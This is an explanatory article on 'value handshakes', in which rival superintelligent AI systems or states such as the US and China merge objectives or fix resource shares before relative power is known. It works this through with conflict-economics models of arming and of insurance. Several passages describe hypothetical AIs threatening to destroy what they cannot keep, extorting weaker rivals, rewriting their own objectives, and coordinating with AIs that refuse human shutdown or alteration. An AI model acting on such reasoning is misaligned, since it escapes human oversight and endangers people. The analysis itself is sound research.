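# Merging AI objectives before relative power is known

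## What it means to merge objectives, and to do it early

A value handshake is an agreement between rival superintelligent AI systems to merge into one system that pursues a mix of their objectives, instead of fighting over whose objective prevails. The usual example comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two systems meet. The paperclip system would have a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack system a 40% chance, and both know these odds. So they approve the design of a new system that will turn the universe into a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks, and each replaces its own programming with that of the new system.

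Fighting would have done them a good deal of harm. The loser loses everything, and both sides have to divert resources from production into weapons. The winner may be left too weak to hold off a third party. A superintelligence about to lose might also destroy what it cannot keep, which in Alexander's worst case is the universe. He adds that two systems able to forecast the result would not need to fight to learn it.

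A peace treaty that gave each side half the universe would also avoid most of these costs. Alexander prefers the merger because some matter may be better suited to paperclips and some to thumbtacks, and a single system can put each kind to its best use without bargaining. A merged system would also deal with outsiders as one party.

The problem with Alexander's 60/40 split is that it sets each side's share by its strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever", so a side that can gain strength before the meeting can get a larger share. A proposed remedy is to merge early, fixing the shares while none of the parties knows who will be stronger, so that strength gained later doesn't improve anyone's terms.

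### Weights, threats and the veil

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number. For the paperclip system, the number might be the fraction of the universe's matter that ends up as paperclips.

The merged objective is usually a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, here 0.6 × U(paperclips) + 0.4 × U(thumbtacks). The weights determine how much each function counts when the two conflict. How the universe is divided depends as much on the shape of the functions, which Alexander's example doesn't specify. If each function simply counts matter, and all matter suits both products equally well, the merged system does best by making only paperclips, because each unit of matter adds 0.6 to the total as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks. If each side's utility is instead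 the logarithm of its share, the best outcome is Alexander's 60-40 split, because 0.6 log x + 0.4 log (1 − x), where x is the paperclip share, is largest at x = 0.6.

Each party's disagreement point is what it expects to get without an agreement. Suppose a war would destroy a quarter of everything worth having. The paperclip system then expects 60% of the remaining three quarters, or 0.45 of the universe, and the thumbtack system expects 0.30. Any deal that gives each side more than this is better for both than fighting, and they can divide the quarter of the universe that war would have destroyed.

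Threat advantage means the better terms a party gets because it would fare better, or could do more harm, if talks failed. The ability to do harm can matter more than the odds of winning. Luke Perrin, a reader commenting on Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), imagined a weaker AI that could ruin all its own star systems and 99% of its rival's. He expected the two AIs to split everything evenly, with the stronger one giving some up. If the weaker AI could ruin only its own systems, he expected the stronger one to extort it.

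The philosopher John Rawls denied that political justice could be based on the principle "to persons according to their threat advantage" (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He thought fair terms must exclude bargaining advantages that people have inherited from the past. To exclude them, he proposed the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the terms of their society without knowing which position they will occupy in it.

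Rival AI powers are behind at most a partial veil of ignorance. They know who they are and what they want, but not which of them, if any, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one party to take control of nearly all future resources. A party that already holds such a lead has little reason to bargain, so the timing of a deal is very important.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi to consider how much a partial veil of ignorance can do. In Harsanyi's result, people who maximise expected utility and know nothing of their own future position will all choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of individual utilities. The paper suggests that deals come closer to this ideal the more evenly the parties share their ignorance,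 though it describes the analogy as loose. Whether the utilities in Harsanyi's sum can be compared between people remains disputed.

### Trading and merging

Ten years before Alexander's essay, Wei Dai (2008) asked why AI systems would merge when they could trade. His message to a futurist mailing list, *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but for as long as the merged company exists, it has agency costs, the losses that arise because people inside a firm pursue their own goals.

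Dai argued that two AIs could merge to avoid the contracts and enforcement that trade between them would always need. They would build a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to verify only once, during construction, that the new one will optimise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

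The argument is only a few paragraphs long and has no formal model. It is persuasive on enforcement and weaker elsewhere. The parties still have to bargain over the weights in the merged objective. One check is enough only if the check is reliable and the parents hand over everything, since an AI that hides a factory keeps part of its disagreement point. The argument also assumes that each AI has a utility function that can be written down, which nobody can yet do for systems built from large neural networks. Within two months, Dai described a further problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), which gives cases where two rational AIs would agree to merge only into a system that violates standard decision theory. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later worked out what a joint objective must look like when the parties hold different beliefs.

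### Forms of merger, and who the parties are

Dai's third AI is a joint successor that the parties build together and hand their resources to, after which they no longer matter as separate powers. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development, an American and a Chinese system cooperate on such a successor, with values mixed from both. *AI 2027 Response*, a commentary on the scenario, grants that the two systems would have an incentive to do this but doubts that they could enforce and carry out the project.

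In mutual self-modification, each party stays in place and rewrites its own objective so that all of them pursue the same combined function. Dai thought this would work as well as building a successor, provided the parties could enforce and verify the change, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. But as minds combine into larger blocs, the process may stall when only two remain, because no third party is left to vouch for either. Caspar Oesterheld defends a similar policy for civilisations that are too far apart ever to meet and so cannot build a joint successor. He argues that they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of utility functions.

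A fixed division of resources settles how much each party will control but leaves each with its own objective, so strictly speaking it merges nothing. It belongs with the other two because parties can fix shares early, just as they can fix weights, and because states already know how to write treaties of this kind. Since the parties stay separate, they lose Alexander's gain from putting all matter to its best use, unless they trade for it, and each keeps the means to break the deal. Forethought's paper describes some intermediate arrangements. In one, the United States and China jointly build a military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to enforce the treaty. In another, the parties centralise duplicated functions until each side depends on the other, much as European states did with trade policy and, for some of them, currency.

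The parties need not be AIs. Alexander and Dai write about AI systems that bargain for themselves. Forethought mainly considers a deal between the United States and China, and extends the reasoning to companies, coalitions and individuals. States could also do the bargaining and build the agreed objectives into an AI system. One commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the Effective Altruism Forum summary of Forethought's paper, proposed that the two countries build a joint "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good".

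A state has no utility function to read off or average. Its leaders have to decide what to put into the shared system, and the other side has to decide whether to believe them. Dai's single check still helps, since two governments can inspect a system they are building together, but it covers only the new system, not what the governments really want.

Human control over AI also affects who can agree to a merger. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai wrote that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, or with one that answers to its humans in a different way. If he is right, states and companies will have to make the early deals themselves for as long as developers control their systems.

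### Two senses of "early"

The word "early" covers two separate conditions. The parties sign before anyone knows which of them will be stronger, and before they have built the arms that would make them stronger.

Two states that have each spent ten years on secret weapons programmes may well accept even terms, because neither knows who is ahead. Signing spares them a war but doesn't recover what they spent. If both expected to negotiate at the end on the basis of strength, that was one of their reasons to spend.

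Suppose two states have built no weapons, and one visibly has five times the computing power of the other. Merging could still save them all the spending on arms, but the stronger state already knows it would win an arms race, so it can demand terms that reflect its advantage without building anything. The case for early merger therefore requires both that the parties do not yet know their relative strength, since only then will they accept terms unrelated to it, and that they have not yet bought the arms that merging would make unnecessary.

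In Alexander's story, a newly built superintelligence reasons that an older and stronger one almost certainly exists somewhere. It considers spending thousands of years on terrible weapons to extract concessions when it surrenders, then wonders why it should wait. It simulates its rival and opens negotiations at once by transmitting the weapon designs. It has signed early in the second sense, but it is still bargaining by threat. When the simulated rival points out that neither of them knows which is older, they move to terms of complete equality.

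### Where the early version comes from

Alexander wrote that story about five years before he reposted it in 2017, so the handshake between parties who don't know their relative strength is older than the 60-40 version. The story imagines two civilisations a thousand light years apart. Each is about to produce a superintelligence, and neither knows whether the other already has. Each promises to protect the other's values if it turns out to be the stronger. Some pairs adopt the average of their two value systems, and others leave the weaker side its own star system. Either way, each goes from an even chance of annihilation to near-certainty that its values will survive, and in exchange gives some help to the other's values.

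In the 2018 essay, Alexander suggests that strong parties might give weak ones extra weight, by analogy with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it pays a player $1,000,000, but only if that player would have handed over $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $5. Most people see no reason to pay. A strong party that gives up weight because it might have been weak is like a player who pays the $5. Early merger gets a similar result without this reasoning, because the parties don't know who will be stronger when they sign, and each insures itself against being the weaker one. The puzzle returns later, when one side has become stronger and has to decide whether to honour the deal.

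Writers on AI policy have applied the idea to countries. *Law-Following AI 3*, a post about AI agents that obey the law, suggested that two leading nations might agree to split the economic gains from advanced AI instead of racing to build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explicitly linked such a deal to the veil of ignorance. The United States and China could bind themselves in advance, so that whichever wins the race to superintelligence respects the other's sovereignty and shares the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both could accept because each prefers a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has that reason to share.

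The guarantee and the gamble have the same expected size, so a party prefers the guarantee only if it has diminishing returns, meaning that the first fifth of the universe is worth more to it than each later fifth. That seems plausible for governments but is much less certain for AIs. A reader of Alexander's story, writing as aphyer, pointed out that a system that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half of it. Such a system can still gain from an early deal, but only by avoiding building weapons and fighting a war.

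Forethought's March 2026 paper turns the argument into a model of a US–China deal and finds that the gains from a deal shrink, on average, as the likely winner becomes clear. The paper notes that parties to an expiring treaty might race for a stronger position at its renewal, but its calculations take each side's chance of winning as given and leave out how either side could improve its odds beforehand by spending on arms.

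## Why mergers weighted by strength reward arming

In some economic models of conflict, the parties choose how much to spend on weapons. These models can be used to work out what happens when strength decides the weights in a merged objective.

The models use a contest function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from both sides' spending on arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe one version, the ratio form, as the field's standard. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, or spending money to win favours such as a government licence. Jack Hirshleifer later noted that the odds in this form depend only on the ratio of one side's guns to the other's. In the simplest version, a side that buys 60% of all the guns has a 60% chance of winning.

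If the parties are indifferent to risk, the same percentage can also represent each party's share of a peaceful settlement based on strength. Read this way, a model of war is also a model of a merger weighted by strength.

### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own illustration, built on the ratio form. Two parties compete for a prize of 100, which stands for everything either of them could get from the future. Party 1 spends g1 on arms and party 2 spends g2. Party 1's share of the prize is

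a·g1 / (a·g1 + g2)

and party 2 gets the rest. The number a is party 1's advantage. If a is 4, each unit of party 1's arms counts for as much as four of its rival's. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use an equivalent term, which they interpret as better military technology or favourable geography. Arms have no other use, so party 1 ends up with its share minus g1.

The example assumes that a party's share of the prize equals its weight. Maximizing a weighted sum of utility functions doesn't always produce shares that match the weights, as the paperclip case showed, but the incentive to arm only requires that a higher weight gets a party more.

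Party 1 keeps buying arms until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to its share. This is its first-order condition:

100·a·g2 / (a·g1 + g2)² = 1

Party 2's condition is the same except that g1 replaces g2 on top:

100·a·g1 / (a·g1 + g2)² = 1

Both conditions can hold only if g1 equals g2. So whatever the advantage is, each side spends 100·a/(1 + a)².

When the parties are evenly matched, a is 1 and each side spends 25. Each gets half the prize, 50, and nets 25, so together they spend half the prize on weapons that cancel out. Neither side can avoid this by staying unarmed, since a rival that bought even a few weapons would then take everything. If the parties had agreed on equal weights beforehand, neither would gain by arming, and each would keep 50.

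Now suppose a is equally likely to be 4 or 1/4. Each side spends 16 in both cases. The stronger side gets 80 and nets 64, and the weaker side gets 20 and nets 4. A party equally likely to be either side expects to net 34.

If the parties have to buy arms before they learn which case they are in, party 1 averages the gain from another unit of arms over the two cases. When both sides spend g, that gain is 16/g in each case, so the average is also 16/g. The average equals 1 when g is 16, so each side again spends 16.

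| Situation | Arms bought by each side | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched (a = 1) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Unequal, and both know who is stronger | 16 | 64 | 4 | 34 |
| Unequal, and neither knows until later | 16 | 64 | 4 | 34 |
| Equal weights agreed before arming | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't reduce arming in this model, though fixing the weights brings it down to zero. Spending drops from 25 to 16 because another unit of arms has less effect in a lopsided contest, whether or not the parties know who has the advantage. The same is true for other odds, since each side under uncertainty spends the average of what it would spend in each known case. With an even chance that a is 1 or 4, for example, each spends 20.5, halfway between 25 and 16.

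Before either side knows who will be stronger, both will accept equal weights, because 50 is better than the 34 each can expect from arming. Once they know but haven't yet bought arms, they can still make a deal that saves the 32 units they would spend on them. The stronger side can get 64 by arming, so it will refuse anything less. The weaker side would get only 4, so it will let the other have as much as 96. This range rules out equal weights. If they split the 32 units evenly, the stronger side gets 80 and the weaker side 20, the same shares of the prize as if they had armed and divided it by strength. They save the same total whether they sign before or after learning who is stronger, but both will accept an even division only if they sign before.

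The exact figures are only illustrative. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions. In the general ratio form, each side's guns are raised to a power m, which measures how decisive they are, and evenly matched parties spend 25 times m. Economists usually assume that m is at most 1. This assumption excludes the AI contest people worry about most, in which a small lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage. The example also assumes that parties don't mind gambling, and a party that does mind gains more from a guaranteed share.

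### Settlements and the value of guns

In the example, each side's weight equals its chance of winning. Real negotiators might give strength less influence. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare two possibilities in a model where the parties first buy guns and then either divide what they have or fight over it, which would destroy part of it.

If the parties divide everything according to their odds of winning, they avoid the destruction of war but buy just as many guns as they would to fight one. If they split the surplus instead, each gets what it would expect from war plus half of what peace saves. That half doesn't depend on how many guns a side has, so guns affect less of the division and both sides buy fewer. If a war between the evenly matched parties in the example would destroy a quarter of the prize, splitting the surplus would cut each side's spending from 25 to 18.75.

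Skaperdas and Vaidya put both rules into one formula, using a model from *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012). The formula divides a fraction β of the prize according to each side's odds of winning and splits the rest evenly. β is 1 when the sides divide the whole prize by the odds and 0 when they use equal weights. When they split the surplus, β is the fraction of the prize that would survive a war. In the evenly matched example, each side spends 25 times β on arms.

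Their model also allows part of the prize to be secure, so that arms cannot affect who gets it. Arming falls in proportion to the secure share. If a treaty divided half of the prize equally and left strength to settle the rest, evenly matched parties would each spend 12.5 on arms. So even a partial early merger reduces arming, provided that arms really cannot affect the secure part.

Strength-based weights can also favour the less productive party. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, the parties compete for what they jointly produce, and resources spent on guns can't be used for production. The more productive party gives up more output with every gun it buys, so it buys fewer. In the simplest version, a party four times as productive as its rival buys half as many guns and gets one third of the output. A merger weighted by strength would give this party less weight because it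 had more output to lose by arming.

### Two models of AI races

Recent models of competition between AI developers support the idea that a contested prize causes much of the waste and danger, though developers in these models compete on speed rather than with weapons.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but all the labs share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, while a common rule limiting how much computing power each lab puts into research would stretch it to 69 months.

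Gan then calculates how much of the extra danger comes from the contest. The labs race both because of the contest and because each bears only part of the risk it creates, so the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. If racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders. If that chance is 25%, the figures are 69% and 44%.

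Fixing shares in advance would remove the contest in much the same way, so this is evidence for early merger. But the percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect would be, because Gan chose the contest's strength so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of that half its other motives don't explain.

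Gan's model also suggests that a safety agreement won't slow a race if the labs are still competing for the prize, because each gains as much from speeding up as it did before. This would apply to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 and which commits them to safety controls and audits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The second to deploy gets almost nothing, and both suffer if the technology causes a catastrophe. Since each party suffers the catastrophe whichever of them deploys, its size doesn't affect the decision to go first. This creates what Tan calls a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational parties deploy even though they expect a net loss. If the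 winner has to share enough of the prize with the loser, the region disappears.

A merger with fixed weights would be one way to share the prize. But Tan's result depends on the first to deploy winning almost everything. If coming second were less disastrous, there would be less reason to race, so sharing the prize would make less difference.

### Arming before the signing

The example assumed that the parties agreed on equal weights before either had bought arms. The main objection to early merger is that the parties may anticipate the agreement. If the weights will reflect strength on the day of signing, both have a reason to arm beforehand.

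Suppose that the two sides can arm only before signing, that neither yet knows who has the advantage, and that the weights will match each side's expected odds. Each side spends 16 on arms, as it would have without a merger. They sign on equal terms and each nets 34, so the merger has not reduced spending on arms.

A plan to merge can even leave both parties worse off than having no plan. If they have bound themselves to a formula that counts only the arms each side holds, and not how effective those arms are, they behave like evenly matched rivals, and each spends 25 and nets 25.

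Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study the same sequence, in which parties buy guns they can't sell back and then bargain under a rule they knew from the start. In an earlier model by John Nash, parties could also choose their threats before bargaining, but the threats didn't reduce the total to divide. In the 2002 model, each gun leaves less to divide, so a rule that rewards threats makes both sides poorer even if they always reach a deal.

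A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, shows how the objection applies to merging AIs. In the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant expected the merged objective to have "weights determined by bargaining". One side argued that sufficiently rational AIs would always merge instead of fighting, because if war with a paperclip-making AI would destroy resources worth X, it would be better to merge with it and spend X/2 on paperclips.

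The other side replied that this gives the paperclip AI a reason to make itself harder to defeat. It would build defences or weapons until its rival would lose as much by defeating it as by merging with it. The rival would respond, and the resulting arms race could turn into a war.

The first side answered that the paperclip AI "doesn't need to invest anything", because both AIs could predict the race and what they would lose in it, and account for this when they bargained. It argued that an AI with a button that could destroy half of what the other valued would get more weight in the merged system. The sceptic still expected both AIs to exaggerate their strength. The first side conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that "we know almost nothing about it".

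The worked example supports the first side once the advantage is settled and nobody has bought arms. Both parties can see that a race would cost them 16 each, so they agree on 80 and 20 and buy nothing. But the prospect of bargaining rewards each party for gaining the advantage in the first place. If they split the savings evenly, party 1's share is 100·a/(1 + a). Raising a from 1 to 2 would increase this from 50 to about 67, so party 1 would pay almost 17 for the advantage, and party 2 would pay as much for the same advantage. If both pay, their advantages cancel out and they have had an arms race anyway. Likewise, the AI with the button had to build the button before it could get more weight for it.

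The argument that AIs can account for the likely outcome of an arms race when they merge, without actually having the race, holds only for the race that would follow their meeting. They would still compete beforehand for a better position.

### Signing before anyone can arm

One remedy is to sign before either side can arm. In the example, this prevents all of the waste if no arms are available yet, and part of it if some are. Suppose each side can buy at most 5 units before signing. At that level, another unit would add 3.2 to a party's expected share, so both buy all they can. Each then nets 45, compared with 34 after a full race and 50 with no arming.

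The reply doesn't always need such an early date, because a head start may not be worth buying if the other side could catch up after failed talks. Suppose party 1 buys 5 units before the signing and party 2 buys none, but both could go on arming if the talks broke down. Each would then end up with 16 units, so party 1 would have 11 left to buy and party 2 would have 16. Without a deal, party 1 could expect another 39 from that point and party 2 could expect 34. Merging would save the 27 units they hadn't yet bought, and splitting that saving evenly would give party 1 a share of 52.5, a gain of 2.5 for the 5 it had spent.

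The objection is therefore most serious when a lead can't be matched in time. Some kinds of military spending don't produce such leads, since a rival can copy the weapon or build its own. AI research might be different, because better models speed up further research, and a rival that waits until talks fail may never catch up. In that case the date has to come before the race for the lead, not just before the weapons that the lead would eventually make possible.

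It is also hard to find a date before which nobody can arm. For AI powers, arming includes investing in chips, data centres, electricity and research staff. Companies and states buy these for ordinary commercial reasons, and had bought many of them before anyone proposed a merger. Some of this spending is useful, unlike the arms in the example, because a data centre can also run services people want. But a party that expected computing power to affect its weight would buy more than those services required, and an outsider couldn't easily tell how much more.

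Setting a date far ahead makes things worse, since both parties then know how long they have to prepare. Signing the agreement soon after someone proposes it leaves them less time.

### Weighting rules that leave out arms

The other reply is to let the parties arm but use weights that don't depend on arms. The weights could be equal, or based on population, or based on each side's strength at some past date, which new purchases can't change.

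In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, an even split removes the incentive to arm only if both sides can count on it. If one side is unarmed, the other can buy a few weapons, refuse to settle and take whatever survives the fighting. If fighting destroys a quarter of the prize, the armed side gets about 75% of it instead of 50%. The armed side has nothing to gain by fighting only when fighting destroys at least half the prize.

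The parties can protect the settlement with less spending than a full arms race requires. If arms affect the division slightly, both sides will keep enough of them to make an attack unattractive. For a war that destroys a quarter of the prize, β must be at least about 0.13 in the model. Each side in the example then spends a little over 3 and nets almost 47. A workable rule may therefore have to let arms affect the division, but much less than they do under weights based on the odds of winning.

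Skaperdas and Vaidya think a society might sustain a low β even where their model rules it out, especially if the society is small and its members can punish each other over time for breaking the norm. This is less likely to work for two AI powers that merge only once, because if one seizes everything instead, the other may never get a chance to punish it.

Parties may also choose between bargaining rules that depend on threats to different degrees. Anbarci and colleagues compare splitting the surplus with a rule called equal sacrifice, in which each party starts from the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to settle, and both then give up the same amount. Threats affect the result less directly under equal sacrifice, so the parties buy fewer guns. When the parties are identical, both do better under this rule than when they split the surplus.

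In the worked example, the two rules give the same answer because the parties can transfer value to each other one for one. The rules differ when dividing things well makes the total larger, as in Alexander's universe of paperclips and thumbtacks. *Economics of Conflict* and the paper by Anbarci and colleagues agree on this, so the choice of rule matters most when merging has benefits beyond saving on arms. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, which extends the comparison to parties that can trade, finds that either rule may allow peace with no arming if the gains from trade are large. If the gains are small, some arming remains under every rule it considers.

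The ranking holds when the parties are similar enough or the contested prize is very important to them. When they are very different and the stakes are low, no single rule is best for both. The stakes in an AI merger are high, and rivals who don't yet know who will be stronger are more alike than rivals who do, so conditions are relatively favourable for the ranking to hold. But the model concerns two countries dividing land, and nobody has shown that the ranking holds for merged utility functions.

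More seriously, a party may refuse to apply the rule. In the example, a side that has learned it is stronger can get 64 by arming, so it will reject equal weights however fair the rule seemed in principle. A rule based on strength at a past date has the same problem if strength has since changed. It also works well only when the date comes as a surprise, since parties that expect a future agreement to be based on this year's arms will buy more this year.

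Even a rule that ignores arms therefore needs an early agreement. The parties can build the merged system later, once they know how, but they have to agree on its weights while each still expects to do worse by refusing.

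## What shared uncertainty about the winner adds

The parties in the worked example were indifferent to risk, so their entire gain from signing came from not buying arms. Parties that dislike risk also benefit from being insured against losing.

### Insurance against losing

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* calculates how large this gain could be for the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both agree that the United States would win with probability p and China with probability 1 − p.

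Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0. Without a deal, the United States therefore expects a utility of 4p and China expects 4(1 − p).

At even odds, each country's expected utility is 2, which is also the utility of 100 units. So 100 units is each country's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble. The gamble yields about 5,000 units on average, but each country would give up nearly all of that to avoid the risk of getting only 1.

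The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives its certainty equivalent. At even odds, the surplus is 10,000 − 100 − 100, or 9,800. At other odds, the certainty equivalents are 10^(4p) for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's certainty equivalent | Rival's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
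| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus is the amount the two countries could give up and still prefer signing a deal to gambling. The deal doesn't create new resources, since they have about 10,000 units between them with or without it. The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided because the favourite faces less risk and needs less insurance.

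An equal split gives each country 5,000 units, with a utility of about 3.7. The favourite prefers this to the gamble as long as 4p is below 3.7, so both countries will accept it whenever each one's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. For parties with logarithmic utility, splitting resources equally is the same as giving their utility functions equal weight in a merged objective.

The calculation shows that a country with a 90% chance of controlling everything would prefer half to gambling, but not that it would end up with half. At those odds, its rival would accept as few as 3 of the 10,000 units rather than gamble. If each country got the least it would accept and they split the rest evenly, the favourite would get 6,989 units and its rival 3,011.

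### The cost of waiting

The two countries' estimate of the odds will change as the race goes on, but they can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they would already have changed it. This makes the estimate a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

The surplus is a concave function of the odds, so its graph is shaped like an arch. A move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equally large move towards them increases it. Since changes in the odds balance out on average, the expected surplus falls over time.

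Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. News due tomorrow will change that chance to 65% or 95% with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,577 or 3,688, respectively, for an average of about 6,633.

The favourite may still want to wait. If the countries divide the surplus evenly, the United States gets 5,789 units by signing today. By signing tomorrow it would get either 5,186 or 8,154, a gamble it values at about 6,503. China gets 4,211 units today and either 4,814 or 1,846 tomorrow, a gamble it values at about 2,981. The United States therefore gains by waiting and China loses.

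China can still persuade the United States to sign today by offering it more than half of the surplus. The United States needs at least 714 extra units, and China would offer up to about 1,230. The paper argues that such a side payment is always possible, so both countries should prefer an early deal even when one is well ahead.

However, the fall in the surplus overstates what the countries lose by waiting if they will sign eventually. In the example, the average surplus drops by 1,776 units, but signing today is worth only about 516 units more to the two countries together than signing tomorrow. They will divide the same 10,000 units on either day, and waiting only adds risk about how they will divide them. They lose much more if waiting prevents a deal altogether, for example because one country wins in the meantime. The martingale argument is therefore a modest reason to hurry, and the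 danger of never signing is a much stronger one.

Economists call the general problem the Hirshleifer effect, after the same Jack Hirshleifer who studied contests. Information that arrives before people have insured each other can leave them all worse off, because nobody will insure a loss that is already certain. *The Two Faces of Information*, an economics working paper, points out that public information also helps people without insurance contracts protect themselves. This is less reassuring in an AI race, where a country that learned it was falling behind might protect itself by arming.

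### How much depends on disliking risk

The figure of 9,800 depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 of the 10,000 units and the winner got the other 9,000, each country's certainty equivalent at even odds would be 3,000 and the surplus would be 4,000. If the loser kept nothing, its logarithmic utility would be minus infinity, and each country would accept any share above zero to avoid the gamble. A real government probably wouldn't do that.

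The assumption that one side must win matters less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that neither country gains a decisive advantage and each ends up with 5,000 units anyway. If each country is otherwise equally likely to win, its certainty equivalent rises to 707 units, but the surplus is still 8,586 units.

The shape of the utility function makes a bigger difference. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also gives a smaller example in which utility is the square root of resources, so parties dislike risk less. One party will have 100 units and the other 25, with each equally likely to get the larger amount, and both would prefer a guaranteed 62.5. Using square roots in the US–China model cuts the surplus at even odds to about 4,900 units. The favourite then accepts an equal split only if its chance of winning is below about 70%.

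A party that values every unit of resources equally gains almost nothing from insurance. If two such parties have even odds of winning, each values the gamble at about 5,000 units, the same amount it would get from an equal split.

Linear parties can still gain by avoiding war. If a fight for control would destroy a quarter of the resources and leave the loser with nothing, a deal would save 2,500 units, and each party would accept an equal split as long as its chance of winning was no more than two thirds. But because this saving is the same at all odds, the martingale argument no longer gives them a reason to sign early. Their reason, as in the worked example, is that an early deal can save the resources they would otherwise use to arm.

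The parties may also differ in their attitudes to risk. The paper gives the example of Annie, who values resources linearly, and Bob, whose utility is logarithmic. The world is equally likely to turn out rich, leaving each with 100 units, or poor, leaving each with 10. Annie insures Bob by agreeing to pay him 8 units if the world is poor, in return for 30 if it is rich. This raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66 and Bob's certainty equivalent from 31.6 to 35.5.

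In a merger, the party that dislikes risk less could get better terms even if both parties are equally likely to win. Suppose one side in the US–China model had linear utility and the other logarithmic. At even odds, the linear side would demand just over 5,000 units, while the other would accept anything above 100. Dividing the surplus evenly would give the linear side about 7,450 units and the other about 2,550.

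It is uncertain which kind of party will do the bargaining. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* distinguishes "easygoers", who have diminishing returns to resources, from "rivals", who value resources linearly and want to use them in ways that conflict with other people's goals. An easygoer might want a flourishing Milky Way and care little about what happens elsewhere. According to the essay, most people today plausibly have diminishing returns and don't care much about distant galaxies, but they might want more after reflecting on their values, after satisfying their more limited wants, or if technology let them benefit personally from vast resources.

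### When arming changes the odds

The US–China model leaves out the temptation for either country to improve its odds by arming. The strength of that temptation depends on how much the country's terms would improve. If the two countries divide the surplus evenly, a country that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% increases its share only from 5,000 units to 5,106. Going from 80% to 90% increases its share from 5,789 to 6,989. A small lead is worth little because both countries still strongly want to avoid the gamble, but a country that is already well ahead has much more to gain by extending its lead.

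So risk aversion can discourage arming near even odds, which ignorance alone didn't do in the worked example. But this depends on the bargaining rule. If each country's share matched its chance of winning, every ten percentage points added to that chance would be worth 1,000 units. A country that expected the talks to fail would also have a strong reason to arm, since the same increase would multiply its certainty equivalent by about 2.5.

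Arming also makes delay more expensive than the model suggests, because the model leaves out whatever the two countries spend on an arms race before signing. If both countries foresee the race, they can allow for it in their estimate of the odds, so the estimate is still a martingale. But the model doesn't cover secret weapons programmes, which could give the two countries different estimates.

### How much of the veil remains

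Part of the appeal of merging early is moral. Two powers that don't know which of them will win seem to be in much the same position as people behind a veil of ignorance, so the terms they choose might be fair as well as prudent.

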